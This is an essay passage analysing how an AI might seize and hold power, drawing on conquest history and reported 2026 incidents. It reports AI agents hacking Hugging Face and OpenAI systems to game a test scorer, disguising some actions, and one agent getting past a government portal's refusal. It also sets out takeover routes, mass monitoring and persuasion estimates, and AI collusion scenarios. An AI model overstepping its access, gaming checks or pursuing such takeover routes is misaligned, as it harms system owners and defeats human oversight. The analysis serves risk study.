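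Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the test's automatic scorer, and none were trying to seize anything. They had already worked out how to produce the test's answers, but believed the scorer would reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version in fact contained no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full administrative rights on one and obtained some private data. They therefore had access to many more servers than they controlled.

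Agents can't hold the systems they seize if their runs end. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many ended together. Other agents spent the following week working their way into OpenAI's own systems and on 19 July gained full administrative rights over a group of research machines. A security alert the same day led OpenAI to investigate. The company began stopping the test runs and later quarantined the model mainly responsible.

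OpenAI's earlier attempt to restore order had gone worse. At the start of July, the agents unintentionally overloaded an internal software service and put it out of use. Security staff blocked the route the agents had used, removed the stolen credentials and rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' messages. By 8 July the agents had found another way in and set up a new message board. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who led the July response didn't know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings that OpenAI missed. If an intruder can return within days of every eviction, the owners don't fully possess the system, even though the intruder doesn't possess it either.

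The evidence that nothing remained in place comes mostly from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, so their inquiry did not cover the deeper intrusion into OpenAI's systems. The records were very long, and they had to read them with AI tools that were often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated, the agents had disguised some of their actions. The disguises they found were small trials, but they could not rule out better ones.

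### The Medicare portal

The intrusion in Australia was much smaller and went unnoticed for much longer. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around a refusal from a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), this intrusion may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

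Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government later released to reconstruct what followed. The agent read some of the site's internal files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or arranged to come back. The company had documented the intrusion internally by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity. On 10 September it emailed the agency in charge, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff read the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening, 88 days after the agent had entered. The prime minister's office heard about the breach four days later.

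The agent had access to the statistics portal and, through its test file, perhaps a little control over it. It disrupted nothing, and the defenders could easily do without the portal, which gave whoever controlled it no authority over anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes an ageing system, separate from the rest of Medicare, and says the minister then asked for its data to be moved to a newer government site.

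The delay before the agency learned of the intrusion is more worrying than the damage. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agrees that the agency might never have discovered the intrusion without the company's email, and says that it was "not super-sophisticated". Lasting possession is hard to achieve only if somebody tries to remove the intruder. An AI that wanted to stay and entered a system as poorly watched as this one might have had months to look for a route to something more important.

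Both incidents also alerted the people an AI would have to overcome. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, Australia plans to make such reports compulsory and set up a regulator. But the search for past intrusions depends on AI. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 processors to have its models search some 50 petabytes of records. A government can command without AI compute, but investigators may need it to find out what AI agents have done, and they have to trust the models that read the records.

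### How near July came to a takeover

Some months before these events, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. Their criteria for level 4 include several warning signs in one case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm, all of which fit the July events. They also include widespread incidents in systems already in use, whereas the July agents were taking an internal test. Level 5 requires that corrective measures no longer work, but OpenAI's eventually worked.

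Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a more alarming estimate in her own name. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the cheating AI systems were known for six months earlier, what happened in July "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the route she describes, agents set up a hidden operation on an AI company's own computers, bring newer and more capable models into it, and weaken the monitoring that might expose them. They come to control the development of future AI as the company hands over more of its work. By then governments and armies may depend on the company's systems, and the agents could use that dependence to seize what she calls hard power. She expected leading models to be capable of the hidden operation, but not the rest, within about six months.

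Nobody can measure half a takeover, so the figure expresses her alarm more than it estimates progress toward one. The early steps of the route are plausible. The July agents made little effort to hide from human investigators, because they were trying to fool a scoring program, and they still got administrative rights inside the company that ran them. One reader of her essay suggested keeping the test machines off the internet. OpenAI had intended to do that, but the agents got out through a service that had to be online to fetch software. The later steps depend on other people's choices. Somebody has to keep supplying compute to an undetected operation for months, and armies have to hand over enough to AI for their dependence on it to matter.

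### Whether there is a capital to seize

Armed force comes closest to being a capital, because it would let an AI keep control of the other candidates. An AI that ran the data centres, the networks and half the ministries would still lose them once someone came to cut the power, unless it could stop that person by force. This is presumably why Cotra's route starts with compute and ends with hard power.

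In 2026 an AI can't capture armed forces by breaking into computers, because they consist mostly of people, who serve nearly two hundred governments. In that respect, the modern world has no capital for an AI to seize. It is less like the Inca empire than like the thirteen American states in 1777, when the British captured Philadelphia without gaining control of the country. Even an AI that somehow gained all of one country's forces would face the others, including several with nuclear weapons. Forethought replies that a country far enough ahead in AI might come to dominate all the others, so that seizing its capital would amount to seizing the world's, but no country has yet shown such a lead.

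States could create the missing capital themselves by automating their forces and running both forces and ministries on one supplier's AI, under one person's orders. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and let no individual direct enough of it to stage a coup. Such divisions can weaken a military, as they did the Arab armies Luttwak describes, whose rulers kept them too divided to fight well. Generals who fear a faster enemy, often with good reason, will want systems that work together.

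## What pacification is for and what it costs

Conquerors have had at least four reasons to pacify a population: to make people work and pay taxes, to stop them from revolting, to keep them from helping a rival, and to get them to accept the new rulers as legitimate. One policy could serve several of these purposes at once. Francisco de Toledo, the viceroy who had Túpac Amaru beheaded, forced well over a million Andeans to move from scattered hamlets into planned towns. There, his officials could count, tax and watch them and draft them for the silver mines, and priests could teach them the king's religion.

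Pacification sometimes has one main purpose. In the early 1950s, the British authorities in Malaya moved about half a million rural people, most of them ethnic Chinese, into guarded villages, chiefly to cut communist guerrillas off from food and recruits. A ruler who only wants to deny people to a rival can keep them fenced in all day, but if he also wants their labour, he has to let them out to the fields, where they may meet the rebels again. Acceptance of the ruler matters largely because it makes the other aims easier to achieve, since a farmer who thinks the king has a right to taxes will pay them without soldiers forcing him to.

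An AI would want human labour until its machines could do the work, and it would have reason to fear revolt while people could still cut off its electricity. It might also want to keep people from helping a surviving government or a rival AI. As long as any of these reasons for pacification lasted, it would face the same problem as earlier conquerors, who often had to spend heavily to make people obey.

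### Control and collaboration

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that control tends to produce collaboration, so most villagers end up helping whichever side holds their village, whatever their politics were when the war began. The side in control can protect its helpers and punish its enemies, and the longer it stays, the more people expect it to remain. A farmer who prefers the rebels but sees them once a month will usually help the army stationed nearby.

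Information explains much of this. An army that wants to punish only its enemies has to learn who they are, usually from their neighbours, and the neighbours will talk only if the army can protect them afterwards. Kalyvas therefore expects few targeted killings where the two sides are equally strong, because nobody dares to inform, and few where one side has complete control, because its enemies have fled or given up. He expects the most where one side is dominant but the other still has some access. Killings in Argolid villages, in southern Greece, during the civil war of 1943–44 broadly fit this pattern. He also expects indiscriminate punishment to backfire when a rival can offer protection, since people gain nothing by obeying if they will be punished anyway.

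Armies may also find it easier to control places where people already support them, so control probably depends partly on support. The theory also concerns wars in which villagers can choose between two sides. Still, it weakens one objection to the idea of AI rule. Army officers might refuse to join an AI's coup because they couldn't imagine their colleagues obeying it, but Kalyvas's villagers obey whoever can reach them tomorrow, without needing to believe that others will obey too. An AI would have to be able to reach them, which for most conquerors has meant keeping armed men nearby day and night.

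### Counting the garrison

In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), James Quinlivan, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, tried to estimate how many armed men that takes. He calculated the ratio of soldiers and police to inhabitants in six operations. He used population rather than the number of guerrillas because he thought most of the force in such operations guards residents and stops them from helping the rebels, and that work grows with the population. The last column of the table applies each of his ratios to 8 billion people.

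| Operation | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Same ratio for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| American constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 18 million |
| United Nations mission in Cambodia | 2.2 | 18 million |
| Indian campaign in Punjab | 5.7 | 46 million |
| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 53 million |
| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | about 20 | 160 million |
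| British forces and police in Northern Ireland | about 20 | 160 million |

Later writers treated the famous figure of 20 per 1,000 as a requirement. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) reports that Quinlivan calculated in an updated 2003 analysis that 25 million Iraqis would need 500,000 foreign troops. The Americans kept roughly 150,000 there for much of the occupation, or about 6 per 1,000. But in 1995 Quinlivan had called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and warned that the forces in them did not always win. He thought large forces were necessary for success but not sufficient. Pacification can also take decades even with a large force, as in Northern Ireland, where the British kept about 32,000 soldiers and police for more than 25 years.

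Jeffrey Friedman's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) later tested such ratios using 171 campaigns since the First World War. Governments with more troops per inhabitant did somewhat better, but there was no support for a threshold of 20 per 1,000, and force size alone was a poor guide to who would win. The table's figure of 160 million enforcers, about eight times the number of people now on active military service worldwide, is therefore an illustration of scale. An AI might succeed with far fewer or fail with more. The German ratio gives a far smaller number, but the constabulary policed a population whose government had surrendered and whose army no longer existed.

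Human garrisons also need replacements. Quinlivan calculates that if a fifth of an army is deployed at any time, on six-month tours, each soldier gets two years at home between tours. At that rate, keeping 160 million soldiers deployed would take an army of 800 million. A force of locals who live where they serve would not need most of those extra soldiers, and nearly two-thirds of the full-time force in Malaya were police and special constables.

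An AI could also use machines instead of soldiers, though it would have to build them first and then keep them powered and repaired. A patrolling machine wouldn't need leave, and one drone could watch several roads. But machines would have more trouble replacing a constable who knows who doesn't belong in the village, or protecting an informer from his own relatives. The United States flew drones over Iraq for years and still needed soldiers on the streets.

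Quinlivan writes that before the Second World War, a small landing party could often secure the port of a country where the United States intervened. By the 1990s, many ports and capitals had more than a million inhabitants and were likely to be the centre of the disorder. He thought an intervening army had to bring such a city under visible control quickly or lose its credibility, so it needed large numbers from the start. An AI that had captured a government's computers would face a similar problem if millions of people in the streets outside could see that nobody was in charge.

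### Whether conquered land pays for itself

If pacification takes this many resources, conquest might weaken the conqueror. A reader called Pongo raised this possibility in a comment on Kokotajlo's June 2020 talk, suggesting that for about a generation a newly conquered region takes at least as many resources to hold as it yields, because the conqueror has to leave troops behind and can't easily recruit the inhabitants. If that were generally true, a small force could not grow by winning, and Kokotajlo's model of takeover, in which each victory supplies allies for the next, would fail.

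The first reply pointed out that the conquistadors did turn the inhabitants into troops. Native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army while he was fighting the Aztecs, and as soon as he won, he sent native armies against neighbouring peoples. Afonso used local men to police the ports he took. Plunder could also pay for more soldiers and supplies, although Pongo wondered how quickly anyone could turn gold into reinforcements.

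Another commenter added that the inhabitants were never one people with one interest. The Spaniards relied on local elites, took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and treated favoured groups such as the Tlaxcalans better. Direct control took far longer, and by this commenter's account the last native rebellion in Mexico ended in 1933. Pongo drew the opposite lesson, that a ruler who doesn't speak the language and depends on other people's institutions has only loose control, and that four centuries of occasional rebellion must have been expensive. A commenter answered that Spain's government spent very little directly on America and received so much silver and gold that prices rose across Europe. Pongo still suspected that administrations expand until they cost about as much as they collect.

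Other replies were about empires in general. One commenter argued that if ruling territory usually cost more than it brought in, no city could have afforded an empire. Pongo asked why, in that case, nobody had conquered the whole world. The answers were that distance slows communication, large ruling groups lose their cohesion, and some provinces, such as Roman Britain, did cost more than they were worth. Someone else observed that large premodern empires seemed to stop growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation.

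Pongo was wrong about the conquistadors, but the general argument from empires is weaker than it looks, because people remember profitable conquests more readily than unprofitable ones. Spain's accounts also omit costs that fell on native allies and private adventurers. The supposed limit of 60 million people is also doubtful, since Qing China ruled more than 300 million in 1800 and lasted until 1912.

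An AI would escape several of the difficulties the commenters listed. It could speak every local language, read the tax records itself and send an order across the world in under a second, so it might control other people's institutions more tightly than the Spaniards did. Its copies might or might not stay united. But its income from conquest could also be smaller. Chips, factories and power stations would be worth a great deal to it, and it might be able to run some of them without controlling the surrounding province. If it could get most of the value from a few guarded sites, it would have less reason to pacify the rest of the country.

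### Monitoring in place of informers

An AI's clearest advantage is that it could learn who its enemies were by reading their phones and messages. It then wouldn't need neighbours to denounce them, or garrisons to protect those neighbours. It would also avoid a problem Kalyvas stresses, that people use denunciation to settle private quarrels. One proposal in an online discussion of AI takeover is to have AI systems watch everyone all the time, so that nobody could discuss bringing the system down, or even write down an idea for it, without the AI noticing.

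The discussion includes an estimate of what this would take. Language models handle text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose an AI that had just taken over could process 10^16 tokens in six months. Eight billion people live a combined total of about 2 × 10^15 minutes in that time, so the AI could spend about 5 tokens per person per minute, or about 50 if it watched only a tenth of humanity. According to the estimate, 5 tokens might be too few, especially if people wrote a lot or disguised what they meant.

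Matthias Mehl and his colleagues reported in 2007 that the university students they recorded spoke about 16,000 words a day, which is about 15 tokens a minute averaged over day and night. An AI that could read 5 tokens per person per minute could read a third of what everyone said and none of what they wrote. If it watched only a tenth of humanity, it would have 50 tokens per person per minute, enough to read everything those people said and a good deal of what they wrote. But it would have to know which tenth to watch, and a careful plotter might have someone outside that group do the talking.

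The assumed capacity now looks low. It was based on a developer using all the available compute to train a model on the equivalent of 2 × 10^15 tokens in six months, and on running the model being five times as efficient as training it. Google reported in October 2025 that it alone was processing about 1.3 × 10^15 tokens a month, or nearly 8 × 10^15 in six months, though small models that need little compute handled many of those tokens.

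An estimate based on hardware gives a higher figure. The world's AI chips had perhaps 13 to 19 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, according to a rough calculation from Epoch AI's estimates. That is enough to run about 10 million chips like Nvidia's H100, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. If these ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed, a model that used 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for each token could process about 3 × 10^17 tokens in six months. That comes to about 150 tokens per person per minute, or 15 for a model ten times the size. Even the lower figure would cover everything people said aloud, but the work would occupy every AI chip in the world.

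The AI could also screen messages with a small model and pass only the suspicious ones to a more capable model, so compute may matter less than the online estimate suggests. It would still need a microphone near every conversation. More than two billion people were offline in 2025, and everyone else could leave their phones at home.

Knowing who the rebels are doesn't make them obey, either. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or at least 15 for every 1,000 people. The Stasi knew a great deal about the protesters in Leipzig that October, but when some 70,000 people marched, the authorities held back their troops, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

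### Persuasion in place of propaganda

If an AI could persuade people to accept its rule, it would need fewer threats. The best evidence on how well current systems persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each change in rating with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

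The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people recruited online, and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such people. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and stood to win up to £1,000. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

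The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI systems to human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. An AI that wanted to pacify people might therefore gain little by being honest with them.

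In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. This shows that the effect can extend to behaviour, although giving away part of a pound is a much smaller step than accepting a new government.

Most of the change in opinion didn't last. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An AI could try to compensate by talking to people repeatedly, but the experiments don't show whether the effects would accumulate.

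Repeating these conversations would take little of an AI's computing capacity. Its half of one comes to about 2,500 tokens, so one conversation with everyone on Earth would take about 2 × 10^13 tokens, or 0.2 per cent of the capacity in the monitoring estimate. The AI would have more difficulty getting people to listen. The participants were paid volunteers who didn't know that they might have reason to distrust their partner. People living under an AI that had seized power would know who was talking, and could refuse to listen or trust a friend instead. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, and note that people may be more open to those they already know.

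Propaganda can prevent a revolt without winning acceptance. Someone who hates the new rulers will still stay at home if he thinks his neighbours have given up. In Edmond's model, a regime can survive by making citizens doubt that others would rebel, even when they know it is manipulating them. An AI in private conversation with millions of people could tell each of them that resistance had collapsed elsewhere. This would be easier than staging a coup, where the plotters have to make everyone believe the same thing at the same moment. The tactic could fail if people saw a square full of protesters for themselves, as they did in Leipzig.

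### Services as reward and punishment

An AI that controlled payments, electricity and phones could also reward and punish people directly. It could restore power to streets that stayed quiet, or block an organiser's bank card but leave his neighbour's working. Such targeted punishment fits Kalyvas's theory, because people have a reason to obey if they believe obedience will keep them safe. In a mild example from February 2022, Canadian banks froze more than 200 accounts linked to the truck drivers blockading Ottawa. Some drivers stayed anyway, and police cleared the streets over the following weekend.

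Cutting off services to a whole district is easier than identifying the guilty, but it also punishes people who obeyed and stops factories and repair shops that an AI might still need. People who lose a service for long enough find substitutes, such as cash, generators and hand-carried messages, which leaves the ruler with less to take away. Controlling food also depends on small details. In parts of Malaya, the British had villagers' rice cooked in communal kitchens because cooked rice spoiled before anyone could carry it to the guerrillas in the jungle. An AI could quickly calculate the rations for such a system, but it would still need someone to cook the rice and guard the village gate.

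## Human collaborators and rival AI systems

Few conquerors could afford garrisons like those in Malaya or Northern Ireland, so many turned to indirect rule, governing a population through its own leaders and institutions. Around 1900, Britain ruled nearly 300 million Indians with about a thousand senior civil servants and an army of some 225,000, two-thirds of them Indian. That is less than one soldier for every 1,000 inhabitants, not counting police. Princes governed about a fifth of the population under British supervision, and elsewhere Indian clerks, constables and tax collectors did most of the daily work of government. The arrangement was cheap, but it meant arming people who could rebel. The most dangerous revolt the British faced in India, in 1857, began among their own Indian soldiers.

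### The allies at Tenochtitlan

Cortés relied on collaborators long before he ruled Mexico. The 98 per cent figure for the native share of his army is, if anything, too low. Restall, writing for Oxford University Press, puts the Spaniards at less than 1 per cent of the attackers during the siege of Tenochtitlan. About a thousand Spaniards were there at the end, so the whole force must have numbered more than 100,000. Most of the attackers were Aztec subjects who had turned against their rulers. A Publishers Weekly review of Restall's earlier book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, describes the Conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

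Cortés could not make his allies stay. At the end of June 1521 the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, about a tenth of the company, and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of allies then went home. They returned in July, after hunger and smallpox had weakened the defenders and the attackers had confined them to one district of the city. The allies seem to have been watching to see who would win, as garrisons do in a coup.

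Tlaxcala, the Spaniards' most important ally, did fairly well out of the victory. The archaeologist David Carballo's *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) describes how it supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food and a refuge. For the rest of the century the Tlaxcalans pressed for semi-autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic", and they kept fighting for Spain from Central America to what is now the American Southwest. In 1591 about 400 Tlaxcalan families moved to the northern frontier as settlers, in return for noble status and freedom from tribute. Other allies got less. In 1560 the council of Huejotzingo wrote to Philip II that heavy tribute was ruining the city, even though it, unlike Tlaxcala, had helped the Spaniards without fighting them first.

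The Spaniards could leave local nobles and tribute systems in place partly because the Aztecs had done the same. According to Carballo, even Tenochtitlan demanded taxes and submission from other cities but did not try to run their politics, religion or economies. The allies knew they were helping Spain, but he thinks they expected it to rule in a similar way, when it was beginning to impose much more direct control.

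### Several conquerors at once

An AI might want human allies because it is in a hurry, as Cortés was. *Cortes, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a January 2024 essay by the economist James Miller, points out that the Aztecs had no realistic chance against determined European colonisation in the long run. Cortés could have waited for better odds, but then another European might have conquered Mexico first. Miller imagines several factions of AI systems in the same position, all growing stronger relative to humans. Each would improve its chances by waiting, but the first to move could seize poorly guarded data centres. One might therefore attack too early, and humans might defeat it.

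Suppose a faction has a 30 per cent chance of winning if it strikes now and a 60 per cent chance if it waits a year, but gets nothing if a rival strikes first. It should wait if the chance of a rival striking within the year is below 50 per cent. With five independent and equally likely rivals, each one's chance of striking must be below about 13 per cent. If human allies would raise the faction's present chance of winning to 50 per cent, it should wait only if the total chance of a rival striking is below about 17 per cent. Since every faction can make this calculation, fear of being attacked can lead one to attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures, without proving it, that some conflict is unavoidable if even one of several AIs would do at least as well by confronting humans.

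The argument's weak point is its assumption that a faction gets nothing if it moves second. A rival that attacks too early may lose and leave the human defenders exhausted, and captured data centres would be easy to cut off. But the attack may also leave the defenders alert and determined to shut down every other AI, which would be a reason to move first.

Miller also expects an AI that is unsure of winning to use terror, perhaps including torture, to make people submit. An AI that could easily overpower humanity would not need to. But if Kalyvas is right that indiscriminate violence backfires when a rival can offer protection, terror should work badly where several AIs compete.

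Competition also gives an AI a reason to keep its promises. If it treats its first human allies well, the next ones will be easier to recruit. Miller cites the long-term benefits that Spain's allies received, though Huejotzingo may be a counterexample. A good reputation is less useful once there is nobody left to recruit. Tlaxcala remained valuable to Spain because there were always more frontiers to fight on, but an AI that had defeated its last rival might have no further use for its allies' goodwill.

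### Whether the AIs would be rivals

Miller acknowledges that his comparison assumes that AIs will compete and have differing interests. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, suggests that misaligned AIs might become allies instead. It revises an ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) in which an American company discovers that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down without a struggle. In the new version, Agent-4 expects this and secretly lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. China's leading system, Deep-1, is also misaligned. The two systems combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into one organisation instead of fighting, because either would probably end up powerless against the United States on its own. Each would betray the other if it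 could seize power alone, but neither is ever able to do so.

The two AIs still act before they are ready. After Agent-4 spreads copies of itself around the world and more than a dozen governments start using it, they control a good deal of military technology, but they put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent. Waiting would bring them more resources, but the United States has far more compute, and its own system, Elara-3, which is loyal to humans, will soon surpass them. They therefore try to start a world war, and when that fails, they offer a deal. In this story they hurry because of a loyal AI, so Miller's argument for an early attack doesn't depend on the misaligned AIs being rivals.

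The scenario is one carefully worked-out guess. Kokotajlo says its events seem a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar events often happen in the role-playing exercises his group runs. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without permission, but they belonged to one company and were trying to pass the same test. Systems from competing developers might treat each other differently.

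Matthew Barnett, who blamed disease for the fall of the American empires, doubts that AIs will form a single bloc. He argues that even copies of one system may want different things if each cares about what happens to itself, and that AIs will get better at coordinating gradually, so people will have time to notice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that AIs could find compromises that people miss and check that everyone keeps to them, but that people in conflict will also adopt AI to gain an advantage over each other, which could make their conflicts faster and larger. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), an AI that shares its designers' aims may stop sharing them if it has to compete with powerful misaligned AIs.

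### Bargaining instead of conquest

A misaligned AI might also decide that conquest isn't worth the trouble. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects such AIs to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property. Both sides could gain from this, and an AI that obeyed the law would not risk destruction in a failed revolt. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2009 that people should worry more about whether future machines obey the law than about what they value. Machines that relied on the law to deal with one another would have a reason not to weaken it by robbing humans.

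Economic models of war, in which fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, lend some support to this view. Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing something worth 100, the AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war for all of it, and each side would lose 5 by fighting. The AI can expect 5 from a war and humanity can expect 85, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives the AI between 5 and 15. A participant in the discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* argues that these models apply even when the two sides differ greatly in power and in what they want. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* adds that the classic arguments for AI risk assume an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. A weaker AI would face a more complicated choice.

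The philosopher Simon Goldstein uses the same kind of model to reach a gloomier conclusion in *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2026). He expects two standard causes of war to be especially likely between humans and AI. The sides may misjudge each other's strength, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody can easily see how the systems work. They may also be unable to commit to a deal. In the example, suppose everyone expects the AI's chance of winning to rise to 60 per cent next year. It could then get 55 by fighting, so humanity would keep at most 45, less than the 85 it can expect from a war now. The AI might sincerely offer to accept 15 forever, but nothing would hold it to that once it was stronger. If its victory became certain, humanity could keep at most 5, the amount the AI would lose by fighting, and better weapons would reduce even that.

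Barnett answers that there will be many AIs and that most will want stable property rights. This helps humans only if the AIs can't agree on rules that leave humans out. In one reply to Hanson, an imagined Native American prophet expects the laws that European nations keep among themselves to protect his people too. European nations were fierce rivals, but at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they and two other governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African ruler present.

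The deal in the AI Futures Project scenario similarly excludes people. The three AIs agree to leave Earth to Elara-3 and divide the rest of the universe, with half going to China's AI, a quarter to Agent-4 and a quarter to Elara-3 on behalf of the United States and its allies. Because none trusts the others to keep the agreement, they design a fourth AI to enforce it, which runs on most of the world's AI chips. The White House knows the terms. The Chinese government knows only of an AI arms control treaty, and later falls from power because its own AI has betrayed it. Such bargains protect people who can still hurt or help the other side, so that protection depends partly on how long an AI would need human work.

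### Allies, dupes and officials

The people who help an AI in these stories differ in what they know. Some are allies who understand whom they are serving and expect a reward. The governments that take in Agent-4 are allies in this sense, although they have misjudged the terms at least as badly as Tlaxcala did. They accept its claim that the Americans shut it down for refusing to help America dominate the world. Allies can supply soldiers, policemen and local knowledge, which makes pacification easier but doesn't remove the need for it. The AI also has to keep them content, and they may leave after a setback, as Cortés's allies did.

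Other people help because the AI has deceived them. The hackers who steal Agent-4 don't know that it is helping them, and Chinese researchers ask Deep-1 to interpret the evidence against its own partner. Deceived helpers want no reward and have no reason to rebel, so for a time the AI doesn't have to pacify them. But it can ask them only for things that fit the story it has told them, and if they learn the truth, it may gain thousands of well-informed enemies at once.

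Officials may obey a captured chain of command even when they know it has been captured. Many of Atahualpa's subjects carried out his orders knowing that he was a prisoner. The better-known case of Montezuma, the Aztec emperor through whom Cortés claimed to have ruled, is doubtful. According to a review in Not Even Past, Restall argues that Montezuma was not a puppet and that the Spaniards spent the months of Cortés's supposed rule shut up in Montezuma's palaces.

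Collaborating officials come closest to making pacification unnecessary, because the people below them are already in the habit of obeying. Germany had this advantage in Denmark, where the government stayed in office after the invasion of April 1940 and kept its own courts and police. This arrangement lasted until August 1943, when strikes and sabotage were spreading and the government refused German demands that included the death penalty for saboteurs. The Germans imposed martial law, and the heads of the Danish ministries kept the ordinary administration running. But when the Germans tried to arrest Denmark's Jews that October, Danish police mostly did nothing to stop other Danes from taking about 7,000 of them by boat to Sweden.

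## How long an AI would still depend on people

Germany put up with Denmark's government for three years partly because Danish farms fed several million Germans and the arrangement tied down few troops. An AI that had seized control would have a similar reason to put up with people for as long as it needed their work. This period of dependence would run from the seizure until the AI could manage without any human work. If an AI seized control in 2030 and could manage alone from 2036, it would have to keep people alive and working for six years to mend power lines and run chip factories. If it waited until 2036 to act, there would be no such period, but an AI that feared a rival might not wait.

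### What self-sufficiency demands

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines the point at which this dependence ends. AI systems are self-sufficient if they have the chips, power stations, factories and robots to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human has suddenly died. Cotra proposed this test in January because people were using the term "artificial general intelligence" so loosely that some thought it already existed. The test depends on what infrastructure is in place as well as on what AI can do. An AI able to run a power station through robots might still fail if people were doing the maintenance when they died, because the power could go off before the AI had robots in place.

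To pass, the AI would have to repair and eventually replace its power supply, buildings and chips. It could run more copies of itself by writing more efficient software, but Cotra expects such savings to run out. After that it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips on them, and build more data centres and the power stations to run them. Over longer periods it would need substitutes for scarce materials, new science, and protection against disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

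People do most of this work now. After Hurricane Helene hit the southeastern United States in September 2024, some 50,000 workers from about forty states helped restore power. The storm also flooded Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina whose mines supply most of the very pure quartz used in crucibles for melting silicon. Both mining companies there had to stop work. Globaia's *AI chain*, an interactive map of the AI industry's physical supply chain, shows 109 stages from raw materials to AI services. At 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, examines whether the United States will have enough electricians, cooling technicians and other skilled workers to build and run new data centres.

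Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She adds that AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a research note on neglected areas of AI safety, credits her with the stronger claim that no takeover can last without self-sufficiency. Her claim is only that AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would destroy themselves too. The note's own argument, that an AI endangers its survival by harming the people who maintain it, is still sound.

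### Hands, repairs and the last one per cent

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra debated her forecast with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written for years about self-driving cars and other robots. Lee's median estimate is that self-sufficient AI is 50 years away. He gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never arriving. If an AI seized control in 2031, it would depend on people for at most about five more years by Cotra's forecast and about 45 by Lee's, unless the seizure itself changed the pace of progress.

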